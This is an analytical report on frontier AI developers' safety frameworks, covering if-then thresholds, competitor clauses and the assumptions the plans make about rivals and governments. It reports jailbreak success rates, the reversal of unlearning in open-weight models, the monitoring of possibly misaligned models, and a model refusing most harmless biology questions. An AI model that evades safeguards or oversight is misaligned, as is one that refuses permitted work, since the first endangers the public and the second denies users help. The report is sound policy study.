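# What frontier AI developers' safety plans assume about competitors and governments

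## Safety frameworks, safety agendas and the actors they depend on

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. Most of these companies publish a safety framework, a policy listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do when they find them. Some also publish a technical safety agenda, a research plan for keeping very capable AI under control and hard to misuse. The two documents together make up a developer's safety plan.

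Each safety plan binds only one company, but the harms it is meant to prevent, such as a deliberately started epidemic, could come from any company's model. The plans therefore depend on assumptions, stated or unstated, about what competitors and governments will do.

### How an if-then rule works

A safety framework is built from rules of the form "if a model can do this, then these safeguards must be in place", each with a promise to delay release or further training until they are. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), an early primer on the idea, works through an example about biological and chemical weapons.

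The "if" half is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the primer's example, a model crosses the threshold when its coaching can give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise.

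The "then" half sets two requirements. The developer may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should neither release the model nor keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development once early tests show the model approaching the threshold.

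It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the decisive experiment would have novices build a real weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in, or sets of questions that are strictly easier than the real job. A model that fails the easy questions is probably well below the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be over it, so a cautious developer acts at that point without waiting for proof. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) records that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all put stronger safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out help with biological weapons.

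Real frameworks add levels to the scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts an OpenAI policy in which a model reaches "High" when it gives novices meaningful help with known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have safeguards ready before release. A model reaches "Critical" when it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a human. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

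The second judgement, after the threshold, is whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, describes the tests that companies apply here, which are mostly qualitative. OpenAI, for example, asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The result depends heavily on what counts as sufficient, which the company itself decides. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve frameworks, found the commitments so vague that an outsider would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. A company that copied the best practice of every peer would have scored 54 per cent on that assessment, three times the median.

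### What a technical safety agenda adds

A framework sets when safeguards must be in place, but some of the safeguards that very capable models need have not been invented yet. The primer's rule requires that a determined user "reliably fail", but the primer treats reliable refusal as an unsolved research problem, with no guarantee of when it will be solved. Bengio and colleagues reported late in 2025 that attackers who had ten tries at getting malicious instructions past a leading model's defences succeeded about half the time.

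In its technical safety agenda, a developer explains how it plans to close such gaps. The research includes removing hazardous material from training data, training models to withstand attacks, monitoring their behavior after release, and keeping humans in control of increasingly autonomous systems. Developers layer these methods because none is fully reliable.

A company can break its safety framework by releasing a model without the safeguards it promised, and an outsider with enough information could detect this. The risk with a research agenda is instead that the research fails or succeeds too late. If a model crosses a threshold before the research has produced an adequate safeguard, the framework requires the developer to wait, and how long it is willing to wait depends a good deal on whether its competitors are waiting too.

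### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024.

Governments then turned a practice of three companies into something like an industry norm. On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the UK Government announced that sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a framework, to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless mitigated, and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep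 the risk below the threshold. The full text, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, has eight numbered paragraphs, none of which makes an exception for a company whose competitors go ahead anyway. Some of the companies' own frameworks do contain such exceptions, known as competitor clauses.

By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Only nine of the twelve policies contained capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index, lists six other companies that had signed in Seoul or afterwards but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI of France and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and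 Minimax.

The documents keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited five leading developers with fuller frameworks but judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

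California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check their claims, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar schemes. Because each company still writes most of its framework's content, the duty to comply is only as demanding as the framework itself.

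### Why one company's plan is not enough

If five developers block requests for help with a pathogen and a sixth does not, a person seeking that help will end up using the sixth developer's model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both acknowledge this problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling safety "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind stating that its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

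Agreement among the market leaders would not be enough either, because some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio and colleagues estimated that these were less than a year behind the leading closed models in late 2025. Researchers have tried to make such models "unlearn" dangerous material, but other researchers have reversed the effect by retraining on fewer than a hundred examples. A closed model's safeguards may therefore give only months of protection against a given capability, unless something else changes in the meantime.

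Safety measures can also be expensive. Limiting what a model can do may reduce its sales, since strong coding ability, for example, is valuable to honest customers as well as to people who break into computer systems. Safeguards also need staff, and the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic saying that several of its teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own standard on time. A developer that waits for a safeguard to work gives up sales and perhaps its lead. The developer bears all of this itself, while everyone, including its competitors, benefits from the lower chance of catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues write that when one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger for its safeguards, the others tend to come under pressure to match it.

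This dependence has limits. During the months when a developer's model is well ahead of the rest, people cannot avoid its safeguards by getting the most advanced help from a rival's model. Securing the weights also matters whatever rivals do, because thieves would have the model without any safeguards.

### Absolute and marginal risk

The plans use two measures of risk, which can lead to opposite conclusions. Absolute risk is the total chance of severe harm from AI. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as a world where a rival's model is already on the market.

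Anterola and colleagues supply a formula that makes the difference easy to see. For any route to harm, the expected harm per year is

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h the harm that a success does. The contribution of AI is this product with AI minus the same product without it, summed over all the routes.

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a year and, without AI, one succeeds on average. A developer releases a model without safeguards, and the success rate rises to 3 per cent. A second developer releases an equally capable model, also without safeguards. Most attackers already had what they needed, so the rate rises only to 3.2 per cent. The absolute risk from AI is now 2.2 extra successful attacks a year. The second release adds 0.2 attacks if the baseline includes the first model, but it would count for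 2 if the baseline included no AI, because the second model alone would have raised the rate to 3 per cent.

The choice of baseline has changed the answer tenfold for the same model, and developers choose different baselines. OpenAI's biological threshold compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so its baseline is fixed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft compares a model with what is currently available, including other developers' open-weight models, so its baseline changes whenever a competitor releases something.

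### Three assumptions, and a way to find them

A planning assumption is a premise about the world, stated or not, without which a plan would not deliver what it promises. Three of them recur in the developers' plans:

- Rival developers will adopt comparable safeguards.
- Governments will act in time, putting effective rules in place before models reach the most dangerous levels of capability.
- Unilateral restraint, meaning that one developer delays or limits its own models with no promise that others will do the same, achieves nothing.

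The last of these, which figures in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, is in tension with the first. A company that expects rivals to copy its safeguards has some reason to expect them to respond to its restraint as well. Both assumptions can be true, for instance if rivals will copy a filter that is easy to add but not a delay that would set them back, but a plan that relies on both should explain how they fit together.

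Developers state some of their premises. Google writes in its framework that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt ...". If they don't, Google's obligations may shrink. If an unstated premise turns out to be false, however, a developer's obligations stay the same, and it may meet all of them without preventing the harm.

A reader can test whether a plan depends on an unstated premise by supposing that the premise is false and that the company still does everything in the plan to the letter. If the result the plan promises no longer follows, the plan depends on the premise. Whether the premise is true is a separate question, which has to be answered with evidence.

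A hypothetical developer, Alder, has a one-paragraph safety plan. It promises that no novice will build a biological weapon with the help of AI. Whenever one of Alder's models becomes capable of helping a novice do so, Alder will withhold the model until outside testers have tried for a month to extract dangerous advice and failed, and it will guard the weights against theft. The plan does not mention any other company.

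Now suppose that Alder finishes its month of testing and releases a well-protected model, but a competitor, Birch, releases an equally capable one with no protection. A novice uses Birch's model to build the weapon. Alder has kept every commitment it made but has not achieved the result it promised. Its plan depended on rivals adopting comparable safeguards, but did not state that assumption.

Alder could repair the plan by promising only that no novice will build a biological weapon with the help of *Alder's* models. Birch's carelessness would not break that promise. But the promise also offers the public much less, because a weapon does the same harm whichever developer's model helped to build it.

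## The assumption that rivals will adopt comparable safeguards

Google DeepMind's technical safety agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), states that if one developer protects its models and the others do not, "an adversary can switch to using the less secure AI system". The paper lists this as a limitation, not as one of the assumptions behind its approach.

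### What Google DeepMind's agenda assumes

The agenda concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as a system that matches the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah and colleagues want to avoid severe harm, meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. They address misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the system to do harm, and misalignment, in which the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.

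DeepMind plans to counter misuse by testing models for dangerous capabilities, training them to refuse harmful requests, restricting and monitoring access, and protecting the weights from theft. It first tries to prevent misalignment by training a model with the right goals, using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. In case the training fails, DeepMind also treats the model as an untrusted insider, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does.

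Shah and colleagues rest these choices on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

- Developers will keep building AI with broadly the current methods.
- Nothing in those methods stops AI at the human level. People will therefore need AI's help to supervise it.
- Nobody knows when very powerful systems will arrive, but it could be by 2030. DeepMind therefore favours safeguards that developers can quickly add to the way they train models today.
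- AI that automates research could speed up its own improvement, which would leave people very little time to notice problems. AI may then have to do more of the safety work.
- Capabilities will not leap ahead without large increases in inputs such as computing power and research effort. Researchers can therefore test their methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next.

All five assumptions concern the technology. Shah and colleagues make none about other developers or governments because they leave governance out of scope, although they call it "equally if not more important" than the technical work. They also leave out structural risks, the harms that arise when many people, organisations or AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. A race between developers can produce this kind of harm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that if one incautious developer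 races ahead, restraint by the others "may not accomplish very much", and they hope their paper will help build agreement on common standards.

Like Alder, DeepMind could therefore carry out its agenda perfectly and still fail to prevent severe harm, because a rival had done none of it. The passage on limitations describes this dependence only for misuse, but it applies to misalignment too. A rival's misaligned system could cause harm without an attacker choosing to use it, and DeepMind's monitors would cover only DeepMind's systems.

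One part of DeepMind's agenda, a proposal to use AI to strengthen society's defences, would help whatever rivals did. For instance, using AI to rapidly patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure would make that infrastructure harder to attack with any developer's model.

Shah and colleagues set governance aside, so they do not explain how rivals would come to adopt the safeguards, or what DeepMind should do if rivals don't. They assume that progress will be gradual, which makes copying easier because a method that worked on the leader's model should still work when a follower reaches the same level. But they also assume that progress may accelerate, which would leave less time for copying. If research that now takes two years came to take two months, a rival that needed six months to install a safeguard would make six years' worth of progress at today's pace before the safeguard was in place.

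### OpenAI's and Anthropic's agendas

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in mid-2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all lacked an explicit strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This is harsh on DeepMind, whose agenda runs to more than a hundred pages. In any case, OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough to show where they depend on their rivals.

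Shah and colleagues, citing a 2022 statement by OpenAI researchers, describe OpenAI's focus as automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Success might make OpenAI's own models safe, but it would protect the wider world only if rivals used the results and did not reach dangerous capabilities before the results arrived. OpenAI has partly acknowledged this dependence on rivals. The Future of Life Institute credits it with calling for global institutions that could slow development when needed, and such institutions would be of little use if every rival could be relied on to be careful.

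Anthropic makes a much larger promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the company was meant to reduce the risk from AI "for everyone in the industry" as well as from its own models. That promise fails immediately if rivals do not follow. Amodei is open about assuming that they will, and unlike Shah and colleagues, he explains how he expects this to happen.

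### The race to the top

Amodei calls the process a "Race to the Top", meaning that one company shows a responsible practice to be workable and market-like pressures then push the others to match it. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Competitors can use the safety techniques Anthropic publishes, and its detailed analyses of risks better equip the public to oversee the whole industry. Customers and the media also sometimes reward the more responsible company.

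He is most specific about recruiting. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice.

Amodei is reporting his own experience and does not name the practices or the companies. A company can also be interested in a practice for a long time without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the dynamic but worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they would fit in, which would mislead the other companies about how important it is. Recruits can also reward only the practices they can see. They can read a published policy, but companies so rarely disclose what they spend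 on protecting model weights that the Future of Life Institute could not assess this spending.

The best-documented case of imitation is the safety framework itself, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after Anthropic did. Governments later did much to spread these frameworks, first through the Seoul commitments and then through law. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller 2026 versions to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the EU.

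Something similar may be happening with embedded evaluators, outside experts who examine a company's work with access like an employee's. Amodei writes that Anthropic committed to them unilaterally, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 2026, called for similar steps across the industry. If this is an example of the race to the top, it needed a government to spread the practice from one company to the rest.

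Amodei admits to "a real tension" in the strategy, because a company that leads the field can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but its lead also speeds the field up. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission, and that its record vindicates the approach. Mowshowitz finds the record more mixed, saying that Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice.

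Mowshowitz also thinks the strategy does more harm than good. In his view, Anthropic's race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) leads others to race too, as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate", so the copying does not make up for the added speed. Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind, so Anthropic could pursue it from second place.

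History supports Mowshowitz on that last point. When Anthropic published the first safety framework, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model, but OpenAI followed Anthropic's example. This shows that a company can start a norm without being in the lead, though one case cannot show how much influence a company loses by falling behind.

The disagreement about the practices themselves is harder to settle. Amodei believes the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he thinks Anthropic's standard is nowhere near sufficient for superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company more than a D+ for its preparations for AI at or beyond the human level. By their standards, a rival that copied the best company would still be badly prepared.

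Companies can also copy each other's decisions to weaken commitments. One of the same reviewers judged that Anthropic had "undermined safety frameworks across the board" by withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. In 2025, the year before Anthropic's rewrite, Google and OpenAI had already tied parts of their frameworks to competitors' behaviour, which suggests that influence ran in both directions.

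### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI's promise to stop competing assumes that the leading project already has good safeguards and that OpenAI can tell this from outside. It also assumes that no third developer is close behind and willing to keep racing. If there were one, OpenAI's withdrawal would remove only one of the competitors. The promise does not require OpenAI to do anything if the leading project is reckless, although a race would be most dangerous in that case.

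Whatever the Charter's formal status, its promise has had no visible effect on how OpenAI competes. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival meets the Charter's description, and it has kept competing with Anthropic, which the Future of Life Institute rates above it on safety. OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is not careful enough, or not close enough to AGI. But its more recent position leaves little room for giving way alone. The Institute notes that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the option of a pause in 2026 on the condition that several companies in several countries stop together under verifiable terms, and that neither undertook to move first.

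### How far frameworks have spread

METR's December 2025 count of twelve companies with a framework leaves out the companies that have none. The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers only nine developers, but the Institute chose them mainly for the capability of their models, whether or not they had a framework. Seven outside experts graded the companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The experts weighted the indicators as they saw fit, and the Institute averaged their grades.

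| Company | Published framework | Grade for safety framework | Grade for current harms | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D- | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | No | D- | C- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | 0.47 |
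| Mistral | No | F | F | 0.33 |

The four companies without a framework are France's Mistral and three Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. Among the companies with frameworks, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the last two editions of the index, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The reviewers found that xAI's framework has thresholds but no procedure connecting them to release decisions.

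*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it is willing to accept. On the danger of losing control of an AI system, companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards.

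SaferAI's results on governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and who checks them, are evidence against the race to the top. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, but the median company scored 20 per cent. Appointing a senior executive to take charge of risk requires no scientific breakthrough, and rivals could have copied the practice from Anthropic's detailed published description of a similar post, but the median score on that criterion was zero.

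Both sets of scores have weaknesses. SaferAI's predates the 2026 rewrites. It measures young companies against industries with decades of practice, and it records whether a commitment is present, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The Future of Life Institute rewards companies for answering its own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, so its overall scores partly reflect how far a company shares the Institute's outlook. It also used SaferAI's indicators to grade frameworks, so the agreement between the two rankings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

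### From documents to working safeguards

A company without a published framework can have better safeguards than a company with one. The Future of Life Institute grades companies on current harms, using safety benchmarks, reported incidents and other evidence of how the companies and their products behave. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no frameworks but received better grades than Meta and xAI, which have published them. Chinese developers work under binding national rules, so a missing framework is weaker evidence about their safeguards than it would be about an American company's. The reviewers still criticized relying entirely on government guidance for protection against highly advanced AI, calling it "complete passivity".

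Tests of safeguards show large differences even among companies with safety frameworks. For Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, researchers try to trick models into helping with biological or chemical weapons and measure how often a single attempt succeeds. In the biological tests, the rate was 2.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. The gap was wider in the chemical tests, with rates of 1.4 per cent for Astra and 5.7 per cent for Neon. The reports on the two models are dated one day apart in November 2026.

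Gray Swan also ran a public contest that month, in which participants attacked 24 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from NVIDIA, which has a published framework. If attempts were independent, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 3 per cent of the time against the OpenAI model and about 70 per cent of the time against NVIDIA's. An attacker who gets past a refusal is still far from building a weapon, and the less protected model may provide less useful information. But attackers can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job, so an improvement in the industry's average safeguards could leave their chances unchanged.

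Safeguards can also change after a model's release, which makes a rival's safeguards even harder to verify. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) notes that companies report how safeguards performed at launch but not afterwards. SecureBio now regularly tests models from ten developers on 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Over the month to 5 November 2026, most models' results held steady, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless prompts to about 57 per cent.

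That change may not have made the model less safe, and it did make it more useful. But the earlier figure shows how much less useful a strict safeguard can make a model. If a model refuses most of a biologist's harmless questions, the biologist has a good reason to try another company's model, which gives that company a good reason not to copy the safeguard.

The assumption is weakest for open-weight models. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how safely leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Chinese developers have embraced open-weight models, and researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say this is closing the capability gap between China and the United States.

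An open-weight developer could copy Anthropic's framework word for word and still be unable to offer comparable safeguards. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it or restrict who has access. To match a closed model's safeguards, the developer would have to withhold the weights of its most dangerous models, giving up the openness that attracts many of its users.

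## Clauses that let a developer lower its safeguards

Some safety frameworks let a developer lower its safeguards if its rivals do not adopt comparable ones. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025, including one from Shanghai AI Lab that is not on METR's list. At least six of these compare the developer's models with competitors' in some way: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

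Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote the comparison as an exception to their normal rules. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon put it into their description of what makes a model dangerous in the first place. The passages vary a lot in length and care, and five questions help to compare them:

- Trigger: what does a rival have to do before the developer may lower its safeguards?
- Standard of proof: how sure must the developer be that the rival has done it?
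- Limits on the change: how far may the safeguards fall?
- Disclosure: what must the developer tell the public?
- Duties toward government: must the developer notify, consult or lobby anyone in office?

The wording of these clauses now has legal consequences in California, where a large developer must comply with its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that fines can reach $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. A developer that drops a safeguard its framework requires could be fined. But if the framework contains a competitor clause and the developer has met the clause's conditions, the developer can argue that it is still complying.

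### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

The most detailed clause is section 4.3, "Marginal risk", of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI added it in version 2, dated 15 April 2025. According to Williams and colleagues, version 1 did not compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models.

OpenAI's clause is triggered when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. High and Critical are OpenAI's own capability thresholds, so OpenAI has to judge whether the rival's model meets them. Development alone is enough to trigger the clause, but when OpenAI announced the new version of its safety plan, it described the trigger more narrowly, as a rival releasing a high-risk system.

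OpenAI must then "rigorously confirm" that this has occurred, so it cannot act on a forecast. The framework does not specify what rigorous confirmation involves or whether anyone outside the company has to be convinced. Confirmation would be hard for many models. OpenAI tests its own models for dangerous capabilities using versions that almost never refuse, since a refusal would hide what the model can do. It could retrain a rival's open-weight model to make such a version, but it would need the rival's help to do this with a closed model.

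The rival's safeguards are also hard to judge. An outsider can count how often a released model refuses harmful requests, but Williams and colleagues note that a model's behavior may not reveal every measure its developer has taken. For example, the developer may be monitoring accounts for misuse. Companies have occasionally worked together on evaluations, which would help, but a company that neglects its safeguards has little reason to help a competitor prove it. OpenAI could probably meet its own standard of proof much more easily if the rival's model were open-weight than if it were closed.

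OpenAI may adjust its safeguards only within three limits. The adjustment must apply only to the capability area concerned, so a rival's carelessness about biological risks would not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. It must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's.

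The last of these limits gives little protection if the rival's safeguards are weak enough. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 97 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help with a pathogen, and the rival's stop 10. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 11, and they would still be more protective than the rival's. Only the limit on overall risk could prevent this. OpenAI gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk and makes the assessment itself, so much depends on whether it accepts the argument that matching a weaker rival adds little risk.

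The clause does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. It is also unclear how far the clause applies to OpenAI's strictest rule, which is to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. The clause covers rivals' Critical systems as well as High ones and allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require". Read broadly, this could include the safeguards OpenAI needs before it can resume development.

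OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is making the adjustment and share information showing that it remains more protective than the rival. It does not have to publish its evidence about the rival's model or its assessment of the overall risk. The clause imposes no duties toward government, so OpenAI could confirm that a dangerous and poorly protected system exists and then use the clause without notifying any authority.

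Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when the new version came out. But OpenAI is more likely to use a passage one section earlier, in its rules for ordinary reviews.

Before OpenAI releases a High-capability model, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of its leaders, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision under the oversight of a board committee. The group must consider, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

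OpenAI does not say whether this consideration should make the group more or less cautious. A careless rival makes the world more dangerous, which could be a reason for more caution. But it also gives a determined attacker an alternative, so the group could conclude that weaker safeguards are sufficient. In that case OpenAI would reach much the same result as under the competitor clause, without having to confirm anything rigorously or announce an adjustment. The one check on this is OpenAI's promise to publish its reasoning for major releases, including any decisive context, although it may redact or summarize what it publishes.

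### Anthropic's emergency exception and its successor

Anthropic's exception has changed considerably since the company's first policy, in September 2023, which allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Williams and colleagues quote Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" is building up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is imminent unless someone stops it, and AI would be helpful in doing so. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

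The defensive argument was that Anthropic might need a more powerful model sooner than its rules allowed, to help stop someone else from causing a catastrophe. A competitor that was merely less careful than Anthropic would not have fit that description.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a much broader exception to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it remained in version 2.2 (2025). The exception applies when another actor passes one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or is "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, so that its actions pose a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own required safeguards in response, because the extra risk from Anthropic would be small.

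In 2023, Anthropic would have loosened its restrictions because doing so might help stop a reckless actor and prevent a catastrophe. From 2024, it no longer had to meet that test and could loosen them because its own contribution to the danger would make little difference.

Anthropic's trigger was also looser than the one OpenAI adopted six months later. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already developed or released the system, but Anthropic could act on a prediction, and it set no standard of proof for one. Outsiders usually know very little about a model that is still in training, so a prediction would have to rest on things like the rival's earlier releases, public statements and purchases of computing power.

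Anthropic did not limit how far it could lower its safeguards. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards "only if" it finds that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise. Anthropic gave the small increase in risk as its reason for lowering safeguards, but did not require itself to check that the increase would be small. It also did not promise to remain more protective than the other actor.

These safeguards were among the strictest any company had promised. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerned models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To release such a model, Anthropic needed safeguards that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security that would protect the weights from criminals and other attackers without state backing. If it could not meet this standard, even with interim measures,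 it would have to withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also stop training models of similar or greater capability until its security was good enough. The exception allowed Anthropic to lower the standard, after which it might no longer have to do any of these things.

All of this was in footnote 17, near the end of the policy. The footnote was attached to Anthropic's rule for changing the policy. Under that rule, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose a change, and the board of directors approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives Anthropic's safety reports. Anthropic also promised to publish the revised policy before any change took effect and to record the differences in a change log. If lowering the safeguards counted as a change to the policy, as the footnote's placement suggests, the public would have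 known about it beforehand. OpenAI's clause does not guarantee advance notice.

Anthropic would also have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own. OpenAI must acknowledge only that it is making an adjustment, which is less awkward for a company.

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would have consulted the authorities before lowering its safeguards. The later version required it to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate, but not to get the government's agreement or advice first. Anthropic separately promised to notify the US government whenever a model needed more than Anthropic's standard protections, regardless of what rivals did. Among the competitor clauses, only Anthropic's required the company to seek a remedy for the situation that triggered it. That remedy depended on another planning assumption, that governments will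 act in time. The weaker safeguards could take effect as soon as Anthropic updated its policy, while the regulation might take years or never arrive.

According to METR, version 2.2 was still current in December 2025. Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0 two months later.

### The sentence Google dropped

Google DeepMind's first framework, published on 17 May 2024, did not mention competitors' models as a reason to change its safeguards. Version 2.0, published on 4 February 2025, warned that Google's adoption of its protocols might depend on what others adopted. This was the broadest exception any of the developers wrote, because it applied to the whole framework and required only that other organizations fail to follow. Google did not say how many would have to fail, or how far short they would have to fall.

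Google removed the sentence in version 3.0, on 22 September 2025, but kept the idea behind it. Williams and colleagues reproduce two passages from Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that still refer to competitors. One acknowledges that Google's safeguards protect society effectively only if others match them, but this does not in itself allow Google to change anything.

The other passage allows Google to adjust a model's recommended security level, meaning how well its weights are protected against theft, if Google's understanding of the risks changes. One example is a model whose capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing Google's.

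This exception is narrower than the one it replaced. It covers protection of the weights, but not the filters and monitoring that prevent misuse, and it applies only if a comparable model is already publicly available. In other respects it is looser than OpenAI's clause, because Google set no standard of proof or minimum level of security and did not promise to announce the adjustment. Google may also adjust the security level for a reason unrelated to rivals, if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the risks.

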